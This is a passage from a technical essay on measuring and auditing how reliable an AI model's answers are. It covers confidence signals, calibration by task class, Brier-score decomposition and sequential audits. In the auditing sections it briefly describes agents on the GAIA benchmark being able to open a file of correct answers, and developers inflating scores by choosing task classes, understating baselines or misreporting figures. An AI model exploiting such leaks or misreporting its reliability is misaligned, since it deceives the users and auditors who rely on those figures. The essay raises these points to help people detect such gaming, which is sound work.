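*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) calculated AUROC separately for six domains of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In the study, 33 models answered up to 1,500 questions, 250 from each domain, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The average AUROC ranged from 0.655 in formal reasoning to 0.750 in applied and professional subjects. The models were least accurate in the applied subjects (82.8% on average), so easier questions don't explain the higher AUROC there. But each domain combines about nine subjects, so these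 scores may partly reflect differences between subjects.

To see what such scores mean for flags, take a class with a 90% baseline and an assistant that flags the tenth of its answers with the lowest confidence. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, the flags would perform as follows:

| AUROC within the class | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
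| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.655 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 32% |
| 0.81 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 56% |

A tenth of all answers are wrong and a tenth are flagged, so the percentages on the right are also the share of errors that the flags catch. Research on alarms suggested that busy users will keep checking flagged answers only if about 40% of them are wrong. An assistant with an AUROC of 0.75 falls short of that. It could reach 40% by flagging only about 4% of its answers, but it would then catch only about a sixth of its errors.

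An overall score can also hide a domain where a model's confidence is useless. The AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was 0.712 overall, but it was 0.889 in applied subjects and 0.485 in natural science, no better than guessing. A developer who saw only the overall score might turn on confidence flags in both domains.

Most of the differences between one model's domains are much less certain than this. When Cacioli randomly split the questions in half, a model's pattern across the six domains in one half typically had a correlation of only 0.16 with its pattern in the other. Models' overall AUROCs were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87. The domain patterns were probably unstable mainly because there were too few wrong answers, as half of the model-domain combinations had 20 errors or fewer. A developer therefore can't rely on a published profile to decide where to use flags,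 and will need plenty of graded errors from the assistant's own answers.

Missing values can distort the results even more. In the first version of the Atlas, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530. The software had failed to find a confidence figure in 980 of the model's 1,500 responses and entered 50 for each. Without those entries, the AUROC was 0.800. This is another reason to mark unassessed answers as unassessed.

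### What a model reports about its own answer

The easiest signal to get is the confidence a model states when asked. Its main weakness is that the figures are often nearly all the same. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of all questions across 12 datasets.

Newer models can have the same problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that in one test condition, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for 118 of 123 answers, and 81.4% of those 118 were right. Four of the other five answers were wrong, so flagging those five would have been justified, but it would have missed 22 of the 26 wrong answers. Confidence might still differ usefully within the top band, for example between answers at 92% and at 99%. The same source reports that Fable 5 spread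 its confidence over a wider range.

Other questions about the answer may work better. In Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, 12 models worked through 38 tasks and then rated each answer from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including how much effort it took and their ability to do the task. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 6.7 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. (An AUROC point is 0.01.)

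These gains may overstate how well the ratings would flag answers that are less reliable than usual for their kind. The researchers deliberately pooled the tasks to test how well each rating worked when the task type was unknown. Models reported more effort on tasks that needed slow reasoning than on quick ones, so part of the advantage could come from distinguishing between kinds of task. Effort still performed best most often when the researchers scored each of the eight domains separately, but a domain contained several tasks, so differences between tasks could still have contributed.

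The best rating also depended on the task. Effort usually worked best for reasoning, while confidence and ability did better for recalling facts. A developer could collect all three ratings and choose the best one for each task class, then test that choice on new answers, since the rating may have done best by chance.

### Repeating or rewording the question

The developer can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If an assistant gives the same date for a treaty in all 10 attempts, the date is more likely to be right than if the attempts produce four different dates. This method doesn't require the model to put a number on its confidence, but it takes several times as much computation and misses any mistake the model makes consistently.

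Questions with more than one right answer cause the opposite problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for a headache drug available without a prescription. In 20 attempts, 18 answers are correct, but they are split between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, so the measure of agreement gives a confidence of only 0.3. When the question asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, 18 correct answers all name acetaminophen, and the confidence is 0.9.

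Wang and colleagues built a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its agreement-based confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. An assistant that used agreement for all its answers would flag many questions just because they had several good answers. Putting these questions in their own task class, where low agreement is normal, would help. The researchers' solution is to add up the probabilities of several likely answers instead of relying on the most common one.

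A related test rewords the question without changing its meaning. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models seven versions of each problem, including a dialogue and a Chinese translation. Seven answers form 21 pairs, and the inconsistency score is the share of pairs that don't agree. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-8B chose option E twice and option A three times, and gave no usable answer twice. Only four pairs agreed (one pair of Es and three pairs of As), so the inconsistency score was 17/21, or 0.81.

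Another of their examples shows a flaw in using this score to flag answers. The problem gives √(*x* + 2) = 2 and asks for (*x* + 2)². Qwen3-8B got it wrong in the original wording but chose the right option in all seven rewordings. The inconsistency score was zero because it compares the rewordings only with each other. To flag answers, the developer should compare the answer the user will see with the answers to the rewordings. In this example, the original answer differs from all seven, and the assistant should probably replace it with the correct answer from the rewordings.

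### Answer length, word probabilities and activations

Some signals of reliability come with the answer itself. Bao and colleagues compared several of these with the share of other models that failed each maths problem, using Spearman's rank correlation averaged across models.

| Signal | First set of maths problems | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency under rewording | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Disagreement across repeated answers | 0.508 | 0.509 |
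| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Average uncertainty about the next word or word fragment | 0.262 | 0.236 |

Length did about as well as the methods that require several answers, so it is a good signal to try first in maths. It might fail where users ask for detail or the model often writes long introductions. People tend to trust longer explanations more, so a warning based on length could appear on the answers they find most convincing.

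The probability that a model assigns to its own words depends on the text that comes before them, which makes it harder to use as a measure of confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers fixed and changed only how they measured confidence in them. Changing the context in which they read the probabilities shifted the gap between this measure and stated confidence by roughly the size of the gap. In eight cases, it changed which measure had the better AUROC. A developer should therefore test this measure in exactly the form the product will use.

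A developer with access to the model's internals can also use its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on these numbers to predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will succeed. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The table shows how probes performed for GPT-OSS-20B, which answered each maths problem five times and gave the most common answer. The AUROCs are averages over three sets of problems.

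| Amount of reasoning | Problems solved | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC of more complex probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

More reasoning made the model more accurate but its failures harder for the linear probe to predict, plausibly because the result depends more on what happens during the reasoning, which the probe doesn't have access to. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest also looking at the end of the response. In their tests, information about how hard a question was appeared early, while information about whether the particular answer was right was more concentrated near the end.

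### Is the question hard for every model or only for this one?

Bao and colleagues' correlations measure how well one model's signals predict *other* models' failures. On problems the model had answered correctly, the correlations still averaged 0.486 for rewording and 0.535 for length. Both signals therefore also react to problems that the model solved but others found hard.

A signal based on general difficulty would flag some correct answers. Some of those flags would be justified, since a model may have solved a hard problem by luck. Others would be wrong. For example, most models may struggle with questions about new drugs, but an assistant with an up-to-date drug database might answer them as well as it answers other questions. The signal would also miss a problem specific to this assistant, such as a broken search tool.

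Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models know anything about their own chances of success beyond which questions are hard for models in general. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then checked whether the more confident of two models was also more likely to succeed. After accounting for differences in overall accuracy, they found that confidence was almost no help in predicting which model would succeed. It was more helpful in mathematics, but only because some models had worked out the problem before saying whether they could solve it.

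They also tested whether each model's success was better predicted by its own confidence, sampled 20 times, or by the average confidence of all the models. The average did better in six of seven comparisons and was practically level in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on factual questions, the AUROC was 0.622 using its own confidence and 0.750 using the average. A developer could therefore improve some flags by asking other models how hard the question looks.

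Moran and Whiting's test is harsh because the model must give a yes or no before it answers. Confidence in a finished answer could contain more information about the particular model. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' experiments, ratings of effort and ability largely kept their predictive value after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes a similar split between studies that find models have some ability to assess themselves and studies that find their confidence judgements poor.

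A model's activations reflect both how hard a problem is for people and how hard it is for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard school students found a problem, but only at 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model solved it. Even so, probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did.

A flag for less reliable answers can be based on general difficulty if the questions that are hard for every model are also the ones this assistant gets wrong. This doesn't require deep self-knowledge. The developer can check whether it works by comparing the difficulty signal with the assistant's own graded answers.

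### Turning a signal into a departure

A raw signal becomes useful once the developer knows how often answers with that signal are right. Suppose the assistant answers every question ten times, and the developer has 1,000 graded answers in each of two task classes. The table below uses invented numbers to show how often the answer was right at each level of agreement among the ten answers. The baseline accuracy is 90% for drug interactions and 55% for lawsuit predictions.

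| Attempts that agree | Drug answers right | Departure | Lawsuit predictions right | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 672 of 700 (96%) | +6 | 256 of 400 (64%) | +9 |
| 7 to 9 | 168 of 200 (84%) | −6 | 208 of 400 (52%) | −3 |
| 6 or fewer | 60 of 100 (60%) | −30 | 86 of 200 (43%) | −12 |

Subtracting the baseline gives each departure. With a threshold of 10 points, only the bottom row is flagged in either class. The same level of agreement corresponds to very different accuracy in the two classes. If the developer had combined the classes, the accuracy for answers with full agreement would have been 84%, which is too low for drugs and much too high for lawsuits.

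Group-wise calibration fits confidence to results separately in each class. It requires many graded answers, because each class needs enough of them at every level of the signal. With less data, the developer can use a version of Platt scaling with one slope for all classes and a separate shift for each, so that the average confidence in each class matches its baseline. A shared slope is probably the safer place to start, because Cacioli's domain results were so unstable.

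Task classes can also overlap. A question about the legal limits on a medicine belongs to both law and medicine, and its confidence should be accurate for both. This stronger requirement is called multicalibration, and *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied it to language models. Within each group, the answers that receive the same confidence should be right that often. For one group, the error is:

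sum over confidence levels *v* of (share of the group's answers at *v*) × (*v* − accuracy at *v*)²

A common method for reducing this error works in three steps:

1. Find the combination of group and confidence level where the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, multiplied by the share of all answers affected, is largest.
2. Replace the confidence of those answers with their measured accuracy.
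3. Repeat until the error is small enough in every group.

Even perfect multicalibration doesn't guarantee useful flags. If the groups are separate subjects and every answer gets its subject's average accuracy as its confidence, the calibration error is zero in every group, but there are no departures to report. The assistant in the capitals and chess example would pass this test. To find departures, the developer needs groups that divide the answers within a subject.

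In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found such groups in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A second model labelled the reasoning by, for example, whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The researchers then used these labels, along with the subjects, to multicalibrate the confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers.

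In their computer-security example, the labels separate overconfident answers from underconfident ones. Among answers with 70–80% confidence after calibration by subject, only 50.0% were right when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the others. These errors cancelled out across the whole group, where average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%.

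Adding the reasoning labels reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with calibration by subject alone. The labels alone did better than subject alone on three of the sets, but subject was more useful on PopQA. A label such as "considered several plausible answers" could also be given as the reason for a flag, if it passed the test of removing the stated condition.

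All these methods need graded answers to questions that resemble real requests. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor fitted to trivia questions may perform badly on political ones. They suggest that predictors based on signs in the model's reasoning might transfer better than those based on a question's subject, and in their tests the reasoning-based predictors transferred fairly well between benchmarks.

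### Asking a model to compare its answers

The developer can also have the model make the comparison directly. Shrivastava and colleagues showed five models pairs of questions with the models' own answers and asked which one they were more confident of having answered correctly. For each question, they did this with several randomly chosen opponents. They then turned the results into scores with methods normally used to rank players, such as the Elo system from chess. One of these methods, the Bradley–Terry model, assigns each question a score *s* so that:

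P(question *i* beats question *j*) = *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*)

The researchers tested this on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions and scored each set separately, which avoids most of the pooling problem. They measured accuracy when the model could skip the questions it was least sure of, averaged over every number of skipped questions. With the best ranking method for each model, comparisons raised this average by 6.1 points over directly stated confidence for Llama 3.1 405B, but by only 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparisons showed a smaller gain over repeated answers with stated confidence, and for Claude they did slightly worse.

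GPT-4o's average fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when it judged which question was harder without seeing the answers. Asking the model to reason before comparing didn't help, partly because it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

For a live assistant, the developer could compare each new answer with 15 stored ones from the same task class. An answer that loses 13 of these comparisons is probably among the less reliable ones in its class. The method suits relative reports because it ranks answers without an absolute figure. But some answer always ranks last, even in a class where 99.9% are right, so before showing a flag, the developer would still have to check how often graded answers that lost 13 comparisons were wrong. Fifteen extra model calls for every answer would also be expensive, although with five, GPT-4o and Llama still had a smaller advantage over repeated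 answers.

### What the newest models show

Recent models' confidence is a better guide to their accuracy in some tests. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June were overconfident, by as much as 29 points. In July, GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy. Three models tested in July also scored between 8.5 and 12.4 points on how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, while the best model tested in June scored 7.8. Judging portraits is one kind of task, so these scores are some evidence that newer models' confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones within the same kind of task.

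In other tests, newer models have not always done better. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.644 for GPT-5-nano and 0.873 for the older and smaller GPT-4.1-nano. Each model answered only 108 questions, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano each got about six wrong, so the order of those two could easily change in a larger test.

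The best models now make so few errors that it is hard to tell whether low confidence would identify them. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* gives no AUROC for GPT-6 Sol on one set of exam questions because the model gave fewer than five wrong answers. On another set, its AUROC was 0.782, with a 95% interval from 0.638 to 0.909. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, that interval corresponds to flags that are right anywhere from 20% to 58% of the time.

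*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models, which choose between given options and return a probability for each, on a larger set of 1,273 questions. The probabilities helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the error rate ranged from 1.71% to 12.77% depending on the model, more than a sevenfold difference at the same cut-off. The best ordinary language model in the study answered 96.86% of the questions correctly, which leaves only 40 errors for testing any flag for less reliable answers.

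A new model can have a higher AUROC either because it corrects its predecessor's confident errors or because it is less confident in the errors that remain. Cacioli took questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence and checked how its successor answered them. Claude Opus 4.5 still got 65% of Opus 4.1's 80 confident errors wrong, but its average confidence in those answers fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. Gemma 4 31B corrected 82.6% of Gemma 3 27B's 321 confident errors but was hardly less confident about the rest. On the 32 questions that only the newer Gemma model got wrong, its average confidence was 90.8%. Both successors had a better AUROC, but only Opus became less confident in its remaining errors, which are the ones a flag would need to catch.

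## How can the baseline and the flags be checked?

Suppose the developer in the second pharmacy example publishes a baseline of 90% for questions about drug interactions. A user then sees a flag saying that an answer about a new drug is 30 points less likely to be right than usual. Anyone who wants to verify that message has three claims to test:

1. The assistant currently gets about 90% of people's drug-interaction questions right.
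2. Flagged answers about drug interactions are wrong more often than unflagged ones.
3. The accuracy of the flagged answers is about 30 points below the baseline.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. For example, the flagged answers may be the worst ones but not as bad as the flags indicate.

### A test for each claim

To test the baseline, an auditor can draw a random sample of recent drug-interaction questions from real use, have pharmacists grade the answers, and compare the result with the published 90%. The answers must come from the same model and settings that users get.

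To test whether flagged answers are worse, the auditor samples flagged and unflagged answers from the same task class and compares their error rates. The pharmacists grading the answers shouldn't see the flags, because they may search harder for mistakes in flagged answers. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong in both groups, but the pharmacists find every error in the flagged answers and only half of those in the others. Flagged answers would then seem to be wrong twice as often, 10% of the time instead of 5%, even though the flags carry no information.

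User complaints are even less suitable for this test. If flagged and unflagged answers are both wrong 10% of the time, the flags are useless. But if users check 80% of flagged answers and 10% of unflagged ones, they will find errors in 8% of flagged answers and 1% of unflagged ones, so the flags will look excellent.

To test the size of the departure, the auditor groups the flags by the size they state and compares each group's accuracy with the measured baseline. An average over all flags isn't enough. If half the flags say 10 points and half say 50, but the true departure is always 30, the average is right and every flag is wrong. (The reason given with a flag needs its own test, which involves removing the named condition.)

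### Scoring the flags

The Brier score, used earlier to score ChatGPT's forecasts about open conjectures, combines these errors in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated chance of being right and the outcome, and a perfect score is 0.

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

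Murphy called the first part "reliability", but here that word already means the chance that an answer is correct. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. To use them, group together the answers that have the same stated chance of being right:

- Calibration error is the sum, over the groups, of (share of answers) × (stated chance − accuracy)².
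- Resolution is the sum of (share of answers) × (accuracy − baseline)².
- Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the baseline.

Within one task class, a group's departure is its accuracy minus the baseline. Resolution is therefore the average squared departure and measures what the flags add to the baseline. An assistant that states 90% for every answer has a resolution of zero.

In the pharmacy example, a tenth of the answers have flags and are right 60% of the time, and the rest are right 93.3% of the time. The resolution is 0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.033², or 0.010. The uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.090. If the stated chances are accurate, the calibration error is zero and the Brier score is 0.090 − 0.010, or 0.080.

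*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines a skill score as the gain in accuracy over the baseline, as a proportion of the gain a perfect forecast would bring. With the Brier score, it is 1 minus the ratio of the assistant's score to the score for always stating the baseline.

| Stated for flagged answers | Stated for the rest | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
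| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0% |
| 60% | 93.3% | 0.080 | 11% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.081 | 10% |
| 20% | 93.3% | 0.096 | −7% |

The third row represents a user who doesn't trust an answer more when it has no flag, which worsens the score only slightly. In the last row, the same answers are flagged, but the flags overstate the risk of error so much that the score is worse than with no flags.

A developer can fix that exaggeration by replacing 20% with the measured 60%. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but can't improve resolution. If flagged answers are right as often as unflagged ones, changing the stated figures won't make the flags useful.

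The 11% skill figure gives equal weight to every kind of error, so it can understate how much the flags help the user. In the earlier example, where missing an error caused ten times the loss of a check, the same flags reduced the user's total loss by 30%. The auditor should report both the skill and the reduction in loss if the loss from errors is known.

### How many answers must an auditor grade?

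To compare two groups with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the auditor needs roughly this many graded answers in each:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Two questions in the table involve only one group, so they need slightly different formulas.

| What the auditor wants to know | Graded answers needed |
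|---|---|
| Are flagged answers (60% right) worse than unflagged ones (93.3%)? | About 22 in each group |
| Are flagged answers (80% right) worse than unflagged ones (91%)? | About 150 in each group |
| Has accuracy fallen to 85% from a published baseline of 90%? | About 315 |
| Does one group at 85% differ from another at 90%? | About 680 in each group |
| How accurate are flagged answers, to within 5 points, if the true figure is 60%? | About 370 flagged answers |

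It is therefore much easier to show that large flags point in the right direction than to verify their size. The formula is only approximate for groups as small as 22, so I would grade at least 30.

Only a tenth of the answers in this class have flags, so a simple random sample would need 6,800 answers to include 680 flagged ones. Sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately avoids most of that work. Even so, checking the baselines of 50 task classes would mean grading about 15,750 answers. At ten minutes each, that is more than 2,600 hours of expert time. An auditor will probably have to start with the classes where errors do the most harm.

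### How the figures can mislead

The easiest way to improve the figures is to choose a convenient task class. For example, an assistant might answer 90% of 1,000 questions about drug interactions correctly. If the developer adds 1,000 easy questions, such as what ibuprofen is for, and the assistant gets 99% of those right, the baseline rises to 94.5% even though the answers about interactions are no better.

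A broad class can also make flags look more informative. Suppose OpenAI put equal numbers of its agents' monitoring tasks (79% successful) and serving-code tasks (25%) into one class and flagged all the serving code. The resolution would be 0.27², or 0.073, and the skill would be 29%, far above the 11% in the pharmacy example. But a researcher couldn't use the flags to tell which piece of serving code was likely to fail.

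Weather forecasters have a similar problem when choosing what to compare a forecast with. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperatures using a relative of the Brier score. The forecasts' resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 when he compared them with a simple forecast based on the previous summer instead of the long-run average. For flags, the fair comparison is with the baseline of a narrow class that the auditor fixed beforehand.

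Developers who publish relative reports also have a reason to understate the baseline, unlike those who publish only absolute figures. If the developer in the pharmacy example published 80% instead of the true 90%, the ordinary answers would be 13 points above the published baseline. With a 10-point threshold, 900 of the 1,000 answers would then get a favourable flag. The skill score would also rise from 11% to 20%, because always stating 80% has a Brier score of 0.100.

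Test conditions can inflate a baseline even when every reported number is accurate. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra had a disclaimer that its evaluation scores were "the maximum at any effort", so a user on a lower effort setting may get worse answers. Choosing the best result can also inflate the score through luck. If five settings each have a true accuracy of 85% and the developer tests each on a separate set of 200 questions, the highest of the five scores will average about 88%.

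Leaked answers have a similar effect. Princeton University researchers found three leaks in their setup for GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. According to their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents could open a file containing the correct answers, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and find copies of the answers online. The researchers have since closed these routes. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, where they are harder for outsiders to detect. If an assistant has memorised 30% of a test's answers and gets 80% of the other questions right, it will score 86% on the test but answer only 80% of users' new questions correctly.

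Grading errors can make an honest assistant look overconfident, because a correct answer given with confidence is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks noticeably improved the agents' measured calibration.

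Random grading errors also make flags look less informative than they are. In the pharmacy example, the software grader described earlier would report 65% accuracy for flagged answers and 90% for unflagged ones. Unless the auditor corrects for the grader's mistakes, the gap would appear to be 25 percentage points instead of 33.

### When a skill score rewards misreporting

Skill scores are convenient for ranking developers, but a developer may be able to raise its score by stating something it doesn't believe. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating their true beliefs. The Brier score is proper, but Murphy showed in another 1973 paper that two skill scores derived from it are not.

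The problem comes from dividing by the Brier score of a baseline that the auditor calculates from the same answers. Suppose an audit covers ten answers, and the developer believes either nine or seven will be right, with equal probability. It can't tell which answers are more likely to be right, so its honest figure for each is 80%.

| Stated for every answer | Expected Brier score | Expected skill |
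|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.1600 | −7.9% |
| 84% | 0.1616 | −6.7% |

The honest figure has the better Brier score but the worse skill score. The baseline's Brier score is 0.09 if nine of the ten answers are right and 0.21 if seven are. A 10-point error therefore lowers the skill score more than twice as much when nine are right, so the developer can raise its average skill score by moving its figure towards 90%.

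The remedy is to take the baseline from separate data, as Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. The auditor then divides by a constant, so the skill score is proper. In this example, if the baseline from an earlier sample were 80%, the honest figure would have an expected skill of zero and the false one −1%.

The auditor should collect that earlier sample, since a developer that supplied it could understate the baseline. A larger audit also helps, because Murphy found that the incentive to misreport shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. A skill score calculated for a whole collection is approximately proper with 100 or more forecasts. Standardising each forecast separately can encourage much more misreporting.

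### Who could do the checking?

A developer has the records needed to test all three claims, but also has an interest in the result. An outside auditor could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the test's rules before seeing any answers. The developer would publish its class definitions and give the auditor the software that assigns requests to classes. Requests that fit no other class would go into one called "other", with its own baseline, so that the developer couldn't leave out difficult requests.

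The auditor would then choose a random sample of real requests. Questions about drugs often contain private health information, so the auditor might have to work inside the developer's systems or ask users to donate conversations. The auditor should also write some questions the developer has never seen, and retire them after use. Comparing the two sets of results could show whether the assistant does better on questions the developer has had a chance to study.

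Outsiders could check the flags without the developer's permission, because users can see them. Pharmacists, for example, could ask several hundred questions through ordinary accounts and compare the flagged answers with the rest. They couldn't measure the baseline for real use this way, because their questions might be harder or easier than other people's.

Some outside testing already exists. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact is building a public, auditable benchmark to evaluate leading models independently (*A benchmark for AI to build trust*). The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is about chatbots' "confidence problem".

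Competitors can also test each other's models. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions a model gets right on every attempt. A rival's model came first with 92.4%. This measure is stricter than a baseline, since a question answered correctly in 19 attempts out of 20 doesn't count as right. The rival model's baseline on the same questions could therefore be higher than 92.4%.

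### Checking continuously

A single audit becomes outdated when the developer updates the model, but repeating an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor applies the usual 5% test at ten equally spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) avoids this with e-values, measures of evidence that an auditor can update after every result. For a published baseline of 90%, the auditor could look for a fall to 85% as follows:

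1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For each right answer in a random sample, multiply the score by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944.
3. For each wrong answer, multiply it by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier is a factor of the kind Turing used, here comparing an accuracy of 85% with one of 90%. When the baseline is right, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.944 + 0.1 × 1.5, which is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the auditor continues. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies the same inequality to economic forecasts.

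If accuracy has really fallen to 85%, the score will typically reach 20 after about 245 answers. If it has fallen to 80%, about 85 answers should be enough. The auditor could keep a similar score for flagged answers to check whether they are still right 60% of the time.

*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends plotting such scores over time. A rising score indicates a period of miscalibration but doesn't identify the cause. A falling score may mean that the forecasts are well calibrated or that the type of error has changed.

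Long periods without problems can delay the alarm. If the baseline stays right for 500 answers, the score will typically fall to about 0.004. If reliability then fell to 85%, the score would need about 690 answers to reach 20, instead of 245. The auditor should therefore restart the score whenever the developer announces an update, and accept that each restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

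### What the Princeton measurements show

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA's 165 questions and the 26 τ-bench tasks. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

The researchers measured 12 aspects of agents' behaviour, three of which they grouped as predictability. Princeton University's *Methodology* page explains how they calculate these. For calibration, they sort answers into ten bands of confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. They measure discrimination by the AUROC. They also calculate the Brier score but subtract it from 1, so higher scores are better on their dashboard.

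Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it has worsened in some of the most recent models. A developer can therefore learn little about whether flags would work from a better calibration score alone, because an agent can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its average accuracy.

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA has enough information to compare each agent with that simple policy. The table below gives Brier scores in their usual form, where lower is better. The last column shows the score each agent would have had if it had stated its own average accuracy every time.

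| Agent's accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.5% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 62.8% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 79.2% | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 46.7% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Only the two agents in the top rows clearly beat the constant figure. Of the other 13, one was about level with it and 12 did worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents because they didn't know their average accuracy in advance, though a developer with a measured baseline would know it.

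The agent in the third row was the most accurate on GAIA, but its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating its successes from its failures, so flags based on that confidence would be nearly useless. The agent in the last row had a good AUROC, but its confidence figures were far too high or too low. A developer could combine its ranking of answers with a measured baseline, as with ChatGPT's forecasts about the conjectures.

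Twelve of the 15 agents had an AUROC above 0.7 on GAIA, which seems promising for flags. However, GAIA combines three levels of difficulty, and some of that discrimination may come from recognising which questions belong to the hardest level. When the researchers separated the levels, calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on harder tasks, though this varied between models. τ-bench is a weaker test because it has only 26 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points at 80% accuracy.

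Publishing the formulas has already helped the researchers find a mistake. Four readers independently noticed it in the measure of how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. An agent that succeeded in four attempts out of five got a consistency score of 0, the same as an agent whose successes and failures were split as evenly as possible. The corrected score for four out of five is 0.36. Readers would be less likely to catch such a mistake if an auditor published only final rankings.

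Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures. They recommend repeating tests regularly and suggest that organisations set minimum standards before letting an agent work with real customers. They also propose studying whether people would trust agents more appropriately if they saw measured reliability instead of the agent's own confidence.

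### Do developers publish baselines by task class?

No major developer appears to publish a regularly updated table of baselines for the kinds of task its assistant performs, with definitions of each kind that outsiders can check. Princeton University researchers wrote in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, that benchmark evaluations focus almost exclusively on accuracy. Even accuracy figures have limited use for flags if they cover the wrong tasks or combine too many tasks.

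OpenAI's success rates for its coding agents come closest, because they separate kinds of work. But they cover use by the company's own researchers, who may give agents different tasks than customers do.

OpenAI has also measured factual errors in a sample of real ChatGPT use. With web browsing available, 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% from gpt-5-main. But the chart gives only one overall figure per model, so a user with a drug question can't tell whether the error rate for such questions is 1% or 20%.

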